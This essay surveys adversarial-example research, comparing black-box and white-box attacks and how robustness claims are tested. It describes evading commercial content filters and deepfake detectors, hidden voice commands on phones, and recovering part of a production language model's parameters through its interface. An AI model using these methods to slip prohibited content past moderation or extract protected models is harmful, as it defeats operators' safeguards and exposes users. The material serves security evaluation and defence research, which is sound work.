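In 2017, ZOO allowed up to 384,000 queries for each untargeted attack on ImageNet. Two years later, Square Attack averaged fewer than 200. Among attacks that use only labels, the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries in 2017, while Debenedetti and colleagues later measured a median of 328 for RayS.

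These comparisons exaggerate the progress because the attacks were designed for different tasks. ZOO and the Boundary Attack continue after their first success to search for the smallest change they can find that fools the classifier. Square Attack has an easier task, since it stops once it finds any change within a fixed size limit that fools the classifier.

Tests under equal conditions show smaller but still large gains. On Inception v3, with the same perturbation budget and query limit, an earlier gradient-estimating attack, Bandits, averaged 957 queries and failed on 3.4% of pictures, while Square Attack averaged 197 and failed on 0.3%. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed 1,000 queries to bring roughly 70% of its examples within 8/255 of the original, and the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 to do as well. Better algorithms therefore reduced the number of queries by a factor of roughly five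 to twenty in these tests. The rest of the overall drop in queries comes at least partly from easier goals.

Many attackers, including the uploader, need to achieve only the easier goal. At one upload a second, 328 queries take about five and a half minutes.

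## The case for black-box attacks as the realistic test

The uploader facing the image filter doesn't have its parameters, and many researchers conclude that someone testing the filter should work without them too. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies keep the parameters of their deployed models secret.
2. An attacker can still send inputs to these models and see the outputs.
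3. A security test should give the tester the same access that an attacker would have.
4. A black-box attack is therefore the right way to test a deployed model.

Experiments on commercial services can support the claims about secrecy and access, but no experiment can show that a tester should have the same access as an attacker, because that depends on what the test is for. The argument for equal access rests on a common definition of security, used by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, which measures a system against the goals and capabilities of the attackers it is designed to withstand. By that standard, a filter is secure if the people it is meant to stop cannot get past it.

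Researchers rarely state the conclusion this strongly. They more often call black-box attacks practical or realistic, and several still benchmark their own black-box attacks against white-box ones.

### How much access an attacker has

Supporters of the argument disagree about what a realistic attacker can see. Papernot and colleagues, who attacked models through surrogates, objected that earlier attacks needed either the model's internals or a large labelled dataset, so only insiders and attackers who could collect a lot of data could use them. Their own attacker sees only the label for each input, like someone using a model that another company hosts. They ignored confidence scores even when a service returned them, arguing that real attackers get labels more often than scores.

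In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge introduced the Boundary Attack and gave three reasons for preferring attacks that use only the model's decision. These attacks apply to real systems such as self-driving cars and voice assistants, where an outsider can see what the system does but not its scores. They need less knowledge than transfer attacks, because the attacker doesn't have to train a surrogate or find similar training data. Simple defences are also less likely to stop them.

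The last reason concerns what a failed attack means more than realism. Brendel and colleagues complain that researchers had claimed robustness too early, after trying only weak attacks. Their example is defensive distillation, a training method that leaves a network's probabilities almost exactly at 0 or 1, so the gradient nearly vanishes. The fast gradient sign method failed on networks trained this way. The Boundary Attack still worked, with typical changes about 8% larger than on an ordinary digit classifier and about 50% larger than on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

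That result doesn't show that a test has to be black-box, because white-box attacks also succeed almost every time on distilled networks if they use the numbers the network computes just before the probabilities. Decision-based attacks also have weaknesses. Sitawarin and colleagues cite later work in which adding a little random noise to the inputs hampered every such attack then available.

Ilyas and colleagues thought that the usual black-box setting, in which the attacker gets scores for every class and unlimited queries, was still too generous. They proposed limits on the number of queries and on the scores the attacker receives, and gave cost as an example of a query limit. Clarifai's nudity detector cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so a million-query attack would cost about $2,400. At that price, the median attack in their ImageNet tests would have cost about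 $22 with all the scores and about $6,500 with only the label. They wrote in *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), a post on the blog of their research group, labsix, that the white-box assumption is "rarely applicable" to deployed systems.

Sitawarin and colleagues, including Carlini, agree that real adversaries rarely have perfect knowledge of the system they attack and so must use black-box attacks. But they apply the same standard of realism to earlier black-box research, which had mostly tested models in the lab, apart from the systems around them. Their attacker has to get past the whole system, including any preprocessing, with a limited number of queries and knowing only the labels it returns. They describe the earlier attacks on commercial services as proofs of concept.

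### Voice commands on two phones

Carlini was attacking deployed products before researchers had developed most of the query-based methods for image classifiers. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) tried to make recordings that a phone would act on but its owner wouldn't understand. They targeted Google's speech recognition on a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6. They didn't know its algorithms, but assumed that it reduced each short slice of sound to its dominant frequencies, as most speech recognisers did at the time.

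They started with an ordinary spoken command and ran it through a program that extracts these features and turns them back into sound, with added noise. This process removes much of what people rely on to understand speech but keeps what the machine needs to recognise the command. They then played the result to a phone and adjusted four settings by hand, looking for a version that the phone recognised but a person found hard to understand.

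For the final test, they played the recordings through speakers about three metres from the phones, with background noise, and paid online workers to transcribe them. Each figure for the phones comes from 40 attempts.

| Command | Version | Phones recognised it | People understood it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | normal | 90% | 89% |
| "OK Google" | obfuscated | 95% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | normal | 75% | 69% |
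| "Turn on airplane mode" | obfuscated | 45% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | normal | 90% | 87% |
| "Call 911" | obfuscated | 40% | 94% |

The attack clearly worked for "OK Google". For "turn on airplane mode", obfuscation made the command harder for both people and phones to recognise. The attack failed for "call 911", because people understood the obfuscated version more often than the normal one. Carlini and colleagues had thought the obfuscated command was unintelligible, and they suggest that knowing the words in advance can mislead an attacker who judges the recordings without other listeners.

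These results support the claims about secrecy and access. Google's system was a real product with hidden internals, but an outsider could still develop an attack by playing sounds to a phone and seeing how it responded.

They also ran a white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser. Sphinx recognised one of the resulting commands in 82 of 100 attempts, while only one of 377 human transcriptions captured the meaning of a hidden command. The black-box test of Google's system may therefore have greatly understated how well an attacker could hide a command. The comparison is loose, though, because the targets were different and the white-box test took place in a quiet room with the speaker half a metre from the microphone. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues later objected in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) that hidden-command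 attacks often depend heavily on white-box knowledge of one specific model.

### Commercial image classifiers

Besides MetaMind's digit classifier, Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers on two other commercial platforms, Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services. They uploaded a standard set of handwritten digits to each service, which automatically trained a classifier and kept its parameters hidden. They then used 800 queries to train a simple surrogate for each classifier. Adversarial examples built on these surrogates fooled Amazon's classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89% of the time, again with the large perturbation budget of 0.3.

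This is good evidence that an attacker can succeed using only a model's labels, but weaker evidence about deployed models, because Papernot and colleagues had ordered these classifiers themselves and nobody else relied on them. The companies did keep the details of the models secret, but researchers already knew that the task was easy to attack.

Google Cloud Vision was a more realistic target, since Google had trained it on its own data and offered it to customers ready to use. Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of skiers, which the service gave labels such as "skiing" and "ski", and tried to get it labelled "dog". They had no list of the possible labels, and the number of labels returned varied from picture to picture. They started from a photograph of a dog and produced a picture that looked like the skiers but that the service labelled as a dog. They allowed changes of up to 0.1,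 or about 25 on the scale from 0 to 255, twice their limit on ImageNet.

The attack shows that an outsider could fool a commercial product whose parameters were secret, using only the partial scores it returned. But Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated it on only one photograph. They gave no success rate for Google Cloud Vision and didn't say how many queries they used, so the result doesn't show how often the attack would work on other pictures or how many queries it would need.

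Their success rates of 94% and above come from an ImageNet classifier that they ran themselves. They compare these rates with an earlier transfer attack on Clarifai by Liu and colleagues, who made no queries to the target and succeeded with only 18% of their targeted examples. This comparison favours the newer attack, because the 18% was measured on a commercial service rather than in the lab.

A test on Clarifai suggests that this difference matters. Brendel and colleagues attacked two of the company's models, one that recognises over 500 brands and one that recognises over 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but they gave the Boundary Attack only the name with the highest score. They selected several pictures with a clearly visible logo or face and published five adversarial examples for each model, but no success rate. A few needed changes as small as those on ImageNet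 classifiers. For most, the typical change was roughly 100 to 300 times as large, and some had slightly visible noise. The attack worked, and most of the altered pictures still looked almost identical to the originals, but it was harder than the lab results had suggested.

### Clarifai's content filters

In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues attacked two Clarifai models that do the same job as the image filter. One detects pictures that are not safe for work, and the other moderates content using categories such as "drug" and "safe". Both return a score for every category. The attack uses these scores to estimate the gradient for groups of pixels at a time, which saves queries.

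The attack succeeded on 20 of the 21 pictures (95.2%) tested on the not-safe-for-work model, with about 200 queries and roughly a minute for each. If Bhagoji and colleagues had drawn the pictures at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be about 76% to 99.9%. But they chose the pictures, so even this wide range may not hold for the pictures that people upload. An attack could do well on a chosen set because the model was already unsure about those pictures.

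One example for the content moderation model is a photograph of a white drug and a syringe. The model at first classified it as "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. After 197 queries, it classified the altered picture as "safe" with a confidence of 0.67, although a person could still easily see the drug. The perturbation budget was 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, twice the common budget.

The uploader in the running example sees no scores from the website but may be able to get them from the company that supplies its filter. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that websites often buy their filters from companies like Clarifai, so an attacker can sign up as a customer, use the scores to develop an adversarial picture, and then upload it to a website that uses the same model. None of the 200 queries go to the website. This makes score-based attacks realistic even against some websites that don't show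 scores. But Bhagoji and colleagues attacked Clarifai directly and did not try the altered pictures on a client's website, which might resize them first or set its own threshold for blocking.

The attack also depends on how precise the scores are. When the researchers rounded the scores of their own undefended classifiers to two decimal places, none of their gradient-estimation attacks, run with the same settings, succeeded more than 28% of the time. An attacker's access therefore depends partly on choices that the provider can easily change, although rounding also gives honest customers less information.

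### A detector of faked images

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) tested a neural network that distinguishes real photographs from computer-generated pictures. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real photograph. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

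They pointed out that a social network or dating site might screen profile pictures with a detector and never publish it. To imitate an attacker in that position, they trained a surrogate with a smaller network. It was clearly worse than the target, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.96. They then altered fake pictures to fool the surrogate, changing each colour value by at most 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. Anything smaller would disappear when they saved the picture as an ordinary image file. (Video files go through heavier compression, but *Nearly Solved?* (2024), a paper on deepfake detection, describes attacks on video detectors that survive it.)

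The black-box attack reduced the target's AUC from 0.96 to 0.22 without querying it, so the target usually rated a fake as more likely to be real than a genuine photograph. With the target's parameters, Carlini and Farid could reduce its AUC to 0.0005 by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel. They call the black-box attack the weakest of the five they tried, but also the most realistic, because real attackers will probably have to work without the parameters.

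The target was a published research detector, so the experiment doesn't show that any website's detector would fail in the same way. The surrogate also had the advantage of training on fake pictures from ProGAN, the same image generator that supplied the target's. A real attacker may not know which generators a secret detector's makers used. Carlini and Farid also doubt that a real forger would need such an attack, since the forger could keep uploading different fake faces until one got through.

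Their result does show that keeping this detector's parameters secret would not have been enough to protect it. A company could dismiss a white-box attack on the grounds that outsiders don't have the parameters, but a black-box attack doesn't need them. Carlini and Farid therefore consider black-box attacks the more serious threat. They still assume that the black-box attacker knows a detector is in place and roughly how it works, because they don't accept a defence that is safe only while attackers are unaware of it.

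## The case for testing with full knowledge of the model

Carlini and Farid would not credit a defence that works only while attackers don't know about it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guide to testing defences by Carlini and colleagues, goes further and asks the tester to assume an attacker who knows everything about the system, including its parameters. Papernot, Brendel and Rauber are among its nine authors, although they had built two of the best-known black-box attacks. The guide gives such attacks the supporting role of helping the tester check whether the white-box attack is working properly.

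### What an informed attacker can do

Someone who has the image filter's parameters can do everything the uploader can do, because having the parameters doesn't stop anyone from uploading pictures and watching what happens. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of attacks open to a person who sees only outputs, $\mathcal{W}$ the set open to a person with full knowledge, and $S(a)$ the success rate of attack $a$. Every attack in $\mathcal{B}$ is also in $\mathcal{W}$, so

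$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{B}} S(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{W}} S(a).$$

If no white-box attack works, then no black-box attack works either, but a white-box attack may work even when every black-box attack fails. The uploader might fail only because the site closes the account after twenty blocked pictures. Someone with a leaked copy of the parameters could work out a successful picture at home and upload it once.

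The inequality compares the best possible attack of each kind, for the same goal and perturbation budget. It doesn't cover the attacks a tester happens to run, and a poorly designed white-box attack can easily do worse than a good black-box one. Much of the guide's advice deals with this problem.

### Kerckhoffs' principle

The assumption of an informed attacker comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, so that only the key has to be secret. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) shows what goes wrong otherwise, using a cipher that moves every letter forward 13 places. After someone breaks it by moving the letters back 13 places, its designer switches to 14 places. The old attack now fails, but the cipher is no more secure than before, because anyone who knows about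 the change will move the letters back 14 places.

A defence may still have secrets. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input are acceptable, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed list of random numbers that the system adds to every set of scores is not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. If the attacker expects scores of 0.93 and 0.07 and receives 0.95 and 0.02, the list is 0.02 and −0.05.

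Whether a model's parameters can serve as the key is less clear. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, set a lower minimum than the guide. They want every threat model to grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries, so the parameters may stay secret. But parameters make a poor key. Replacing them means training the model again, which takes little compute for a small file classifier and a great deal for a large language model. New parameters also don't shut out an attacker as a new key does, because similarly trained models share many adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues' surrogate attack on Magika relied on this overlap.

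### Why a failed attack proves little

A model's robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Testers can't try every attack, so they measure accuracy under one or a few. That figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because another attack might cause errors on inputs that the model classified correctly in the test.

Random testing is the weakest attack, and it shows how loose the bound can be. A system that fails once in a billion random situations will almost certainly pass a million trials, and it takes about 693 million trials to have an even chance of seeing at least one failure. A deliberate attack is a far more efficient way to search for failures, but if it finds none, either there were none to find or the search was poor.

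Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give the gap a name. Let $L$ be the model's average loss under the worst inputs within the budget, and $\hat L(a)$ its average loss under attack $a$. The model's obscurity to that attack is

$$\text{obscurity}(a) = L - \hat L(a).$$

Nobody can compute $L$ for a large network, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on the gap. PixelDefend, a defence that tries to clean pictures before classifying them, had an accuracy of 75% under the original type of attack but below 10% when re-tested with a stronger one. The accuracy of another defence, the High-level Guided Denoiser, fell from 75% to zero.

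### Gradient masking

When a white-box attack fails on a model that is still vulnerable, the usual cause is gradient masking, a defect that makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing its adversarial examples. For example, suppose the operator of an undefended image filter rounds its scores to eight decimal places. As the picture changes, each score now stays constant between small jumps. The gradient calculation gives zero wherever the score is constant, so a white-box attack has no direction to follow. The filter is still as easy to fool as before, because an attacker can compare the scores of two pictures far enough apart to span many jumps, or remove the rounding from a copy of the model.

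Athalye and colleagues found three common causes of masked gradients in defences. Some defences contain an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others make random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice is wrong for the next. Still others run a long chain of computations in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. Masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for marks on ballots that became so confident in training that the limited precision of computer arithmetic made their gradients exactly zero.

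Black-box attacks can expose masking because they don't use the target's gradients. The 2019 guide recommends running at least three kinds alongside the white-box attack.

| Attack | Why masking may not affect it | What can still make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-free, such as ZOO or NES | It compares scores at separate points | Coarsely rounded or hidden scores, randomness in the model |
| Decision-based, such as the Boundary Attack | It needs only the label | Too few queries, randomness in the model |
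| Transfer | It takes gradients from a surrogate | A surrogate that is too unlike the target |

The white-box attack should do best in every comparison. If another attack does better, the tester should suspect the white-box attack, look at the inputs where it failed, and improve it. Carlini and colleagues add several checks that need no second method. An attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step, a larger budget should never lower the success rate, and doubling the number of steps should make no difference once the attack has converged. Random noise shouldn't find adversarial examples that the attack missed.

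A defence can pass these checks. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress a picture before classifying it, one defence's accuracy collapsed under attacks designed to get around masking, but another kept most of its accuracy. The attack that used the second defence's true gradients was the best or close to the best of those tried, as it should be, although an attack with approximate gradients sometimes did better at a budget of 16/255. Passing the checks doesn't prove that a defence works. According to the guide, a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on the checklist, and some of the strongest defences don't satisfy them all.

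Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues re-tested, shows how the check works. The defence replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, like the level in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, they reported 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack. But a black-box attack using examples transferred from another model was more effective, lowering the accuracy to 67%.

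Athalye and colleagues then repaired the white-box attack. They still ran the picture through the real encoding, but replaced the encoding with a smooth ramp when calculating the gradient. Accuracy dropped to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The transfer attack had exposed the fault but greatly understated it. A tester who had stopped at 67% would have thought the defence useful, when it made the model easier to attack.

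### Counting image by image

Comparing overall success rates can hide the fault. Suppose that a tester runs a white-box attack and a black-box attack on 100 images that the model classifies correctly, and each attack leaves 60 of them standing. The two attacks may have succeeded on different images:

| Which attack fooled the model | Images |
|---|---|
| Only the white-box attack | 30 |
| Only the black-box attack | 30 |
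| Both | 10 |
| Neither | 30 |

An attacker can use whichever attack works on a given image, so only 30 images are safe. Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. The guide asks for the figure on the left, which takes the worst attack for each image before averaging:

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_x \min_a c_a(x) = 0.30 \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{100}\sum_x c_a(x) = 0.60.$$

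A paper that reported 60% would have doubled the model's apparent robustness. The count also shows a possible sign of masking that is missing from the totals. Both attacks succeeded 40% of the time, but on 30 images the black-box attack succeeded where the white-box attack failed. Carlini and colleagues expect very few such images when the white-box attack is sound.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) automated both ideas in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended image classifiers. Their standard test runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. The first three use gradients and the last is Square Attack. If Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2%, the software warns that the result may be unreliable. They added the warning after testing a model whose designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. After the gradient attacks,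 Square Attack lowered the model's accuracy by more than ten further points, to 18.5%. Running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one lowered it to 7.4%.

### Two rounds of re-testing

The 2019 guide drew on earlier failed defences. Athalye and colleagues had examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly under the threat model stated in each paper. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their designers' claims.

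Many of the 2018 papers had not tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. By 2020 almost all papers did, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined whether that had solved the problem. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and got around all of them. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results. Because of how the defences were chosen, the result isn't an estimate of how many defences fail in general. But all thirteen papers had passed peer review, even though their tests, which looked careful, had missed the weaknesses.

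One of the defences, k-winners-take-all, masked gradients on purpose. It sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero, so even a tiny change to the picture changes which values are kept and makes the output jump. Its designers reported 50% accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. They had tested it with gradient attacks and with a transfer attack, which they described as the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed with that description, because two networks with the same design can still differ a great deal inside. They note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robustness.

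Their own attack averaged out the jumps. At each of 100 steps, they estimated the slope from 20,000 small random changes to the picture, much as NES does, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. This took two million evaluations per picture, far more than the uploader could send to a website, but a tester with a copy of the model can run as many as the computing budget allows. The attack used a black-box method under a white-box threat model.

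No standard set of black-box checks would have been enough for all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues argue informally that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. RobustBench's automated test only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely by hand.

A later proposal tests the attack instead of the defence. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, plant an adversarial example and check whether the attack finds it:

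1. Take a picture and make random variations of it, some well within the perturbation budget and some exactly at its limit.
2. Keep the defended network as it is, apart from its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to give the two groups of variations different labels. If it separates them perfectly, every picture at the limit is now an adversarial example.
4. Run the original attack on the altered network.

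Zimmermann and colleagues test whether an attack is strong enough to support a claim of robustness by planting adversarial examples for it to find. An attack that finds none is too weak. They also run a random search with about as many tries, to make sure that the planted examples aren't too easy to find. Of thirteen published evaluations, eleven failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. The test also works with black-box attacks, so it could show whether a failed black-box attack is evidence of robustness.

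*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds the same problem in privacy research, where fixed attacks had made some defences against the reconstruction of training data look more effective than they were.

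### How parameters can leak

The case for testing with full knowledge also depends on how long a model's details stay secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered exact information about the parameters of OpenAI's models through the interface that paying customers used.

A language model of this kind chooses its next token, a word or part of a word, by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. For a prompt $p$, the network first computes a list $g(p)$ of $h$ numbers. Its last layer multiplies that list by a matrix $W$ with one row per token:

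$$z = W\,g(p).$$

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while $h$ is typically a few thousand, so the list of scores $z$ can vary in only $h$ independent ways. An attacker who collects scores for many random prompts will find that, after the first $h$ lists, every new one is a combination of earlier ones. On an open model called Pythia, the number of independent lists stopped growing at 2,048, the true value of $h$. A standard matrix calculation on the same scores then recovers $W$, up to multiplication by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix.

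OpenAI's interface didn't return all the scores. It gave log-probabilities for the top five tokens, but customers could also add a bias to the score of any token they chose. If the attacker adds a large bias $b$ to token $i$, it enters the top five alongside the usual favourite, token $r$. Both log-probabilities contain the same unknown constant, which cancels when the attacker subtracts one from the other:

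$$z_i - z_r = y_i - y_r - b,$$

where $y_i$ and $y_r$ are the log-probabilities that the interface returns. Each query reveals four scores relative to the favourite, and the attacker works through the vocabulary four tokens at a time.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the whole last layer of two older models, ada for about $4 and babbage for about $12. They also found $h$ for two versions of the much larger gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed both values. They estimated that extracting the whole last layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not do it.

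Under the guide's second condition, at least this part of the parameters was not an acceptable secret. But it was only the last layer. The 2024 paper offers no obvious way to recover the next one and names no immediate practical use for what it recovered. An attacker with only the last layer still can't compute the gradients that a white-box attack needs.

### When the secrets hold

That limit supports an objection to the argument for white-box testing. If attackers never learn a system's secrets, a white-box test can make it look more dangerous than it is. Nasr and colleagues fooled Magika far less often using a surrogate model than using its real parameters. Uesato and colleagues considered much of the reported progress against white-box attacks an illusion but accepted that defences had improved against black-box ones. Their example of this improvement was the same denoiser whose accuracy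 they had cut to zero. Some researchers design defences only for attackers without the parameters, as in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026).

This reply is consistent with the 2019 guide, in which Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack should count against a defence only if it stays within the threat model stated by the defence's designers. If the operator of the image filter promises only that uploaders can't get past it, a white-box attack doesn't show that the promise is false.

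A white-box test can also be too harsh to help the operator choose between filters. Classifiers with no special defence usually fall to near 0% accuracy under a good white-box attack. Two such filters would get the same score, even if one took an uploader ten minutes to fool and the other took a month.

Preparing for an attacker who never arrives also has a downside. The defence that has best survived re-testing is adversarial training, and every highly robust CIFAR-10 model that Croce and colleagues examined was noticeably less accurate on ordinary pictures than a normally trained one. With a similar loss of accuracy, the image filter would block more harmless pictures and let through more prohibited ones, even when nobody was attacking it. Carlini and colleagues agree that where attacks are unlikely and errors do little harm, any loss of ordinary accuracy may be too much.

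An operator who relies on secrecy must still judge whether outsiders can discover the secrets, and the 2024 extraction shows how hard that is. OpenAI and Google offered token biases and log-probabilities because customers had legitimate uses for them. Both companies changed their interfaces only after the researchers told them what outsiders could learn by combining the two.

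## The case that real attackers use neither method

Researchers carried out the attacks that extracted part of OpenAI's models and those that fooled Clarifai, Google Cloud Vision and Gmail. People who attack deployed models for money seem to work differently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that they rely on guesswork, simple tricks and knowledge of their trade. If so, an attack like HopSkipJump may be about as far from real practice as one that uses the model's parameters.

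Apruzzese and colleagues recalled in a talk that the idea came out of a research seminar in July 2022. Kathrin Grosse, who studies how companies handle machine-learning security, presented a survey in which practitioners had answered questions about defences with "Why do so?" People from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

An attacker who guesses and watches what happens still has only black-box access, so the disagreement is about method, particularly whether attackers run the search algorithms researchers publish.

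### Facebook's spam defences

A spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture on Facebook has to get past four layers of defence. The first looks for scripts and bots, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as acting faster than an ordinary user. Only the fourth examines the content, using deep-learning models like those that researchers usually attack.

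At one upload a second, even a RayS attack would probably fail at the first layer, which blocks rapid repeated queries. A slower attacker who is blocked can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may remove the post, ban the account, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait before acting, and it may respond differently to the same picture another time. Label-only attacks need clear yes-or-no answers, which Facebook's responses often wouldn't provide.

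This is good evidence that query-based attacks are harder on a large social network than in the lab. It is weaker evidence about transfer attacks, which may need only one upload from an ordinary-looking account.

### A hundred phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples that criminals had used. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

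They then studied a security company's phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to recognise pages that imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most commonly targeted sites. Two of the researchers inspected about 4,600 of these by eye until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The other pages they inspected were simply unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

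The phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23, used cropping on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades, and Apruzzese and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had computed a gradient.

The sample includes only pages that left the detector unsure, which is a serious gap. An attack that stops just across the decision boundary, as the Boundary Attack does, would probably produce such pages. An attack that keeps pushing the score down could leave the detector confidently wrong, and the page would never reach an analyst. Someone looking at screenshots is also more likely to find blurred logos than changes too small to see. Even if phishers made all 100 pages by hand, a random sample of that size would be consistent with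 up to about 3% of such pages being made by computed attacks.

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't prove how an attacker made a particular page without asking the attacker. On a conference poster, they wrote that real attackers may compute gradients, but nobody can prove it yet. Their evidence that simple tricks work is much stronger than their evidence that nobody uses complicated ones.

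### An evasion contest

The third case study is a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The pages had to look the same in a browser, and the detectors returned a phishing probability for each attempt. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

The organisers ranked these teams by how many queries they had used: 320, 343, 608 and 9,982. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to train copies of the detectors, but when they saw that the leading team had made only a few hundred queries, they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. The team in fourth place seems to have automated its attack.

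The contest shows that experts can do without a published algorithm, but not that they would choose to, because the rules rewarded teams for using fewer queries. The automated attack also achieved a perfect score, probably with little human effort.

Academic research has mostly dealt with other problems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% tested on images, while 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% experimented on real systems. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, ranked adversarial examples below other threats for economic reasons. He said an attacker's main expense is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable signature, rather than computing an adversarial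 example.

### Small changes and attackers' goals

Most published attacks make a small change to a given input. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would need imperceptible changes, and found no convincing case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate obvious cropping. Spammers can create their images from scratch. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

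Someone who crops a picture or blurs a logo usually won't stay within a white-box test's perturbation budget, which weakens the argument that such a test covers everything a black-box attacker could do. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier with the best defence then known against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3. They could fool it every time by altering only the background and leaving the digit readable. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle needed a median of six queries to fool it.

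Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to alter the input. If a model misclassifies some unaltered inputs, an attacker with many to choose from can keep submitting them until one gets through. Carlini and Farid expected forgers to do this with fake faces. Defences that reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs make this attack easier.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed about how much weight ordinary errors should get. He argued that a security tester should also ask whether an attacker can easily find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. The fast gradient sign method produces such errors on most undefended models. Gilmer and colleagues therefore give a good reason to add crude changes to a security test, but a weaker reason to leave out computed changes.

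### How much access outsiders have

Whether attackers could use the published methods depends partly on how much access companies give them. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders enough access for white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion.

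They also asked how many queries an outsider could send, and compared the answers with the number that published black-box attacks need.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Attack papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.6% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.5% | – |

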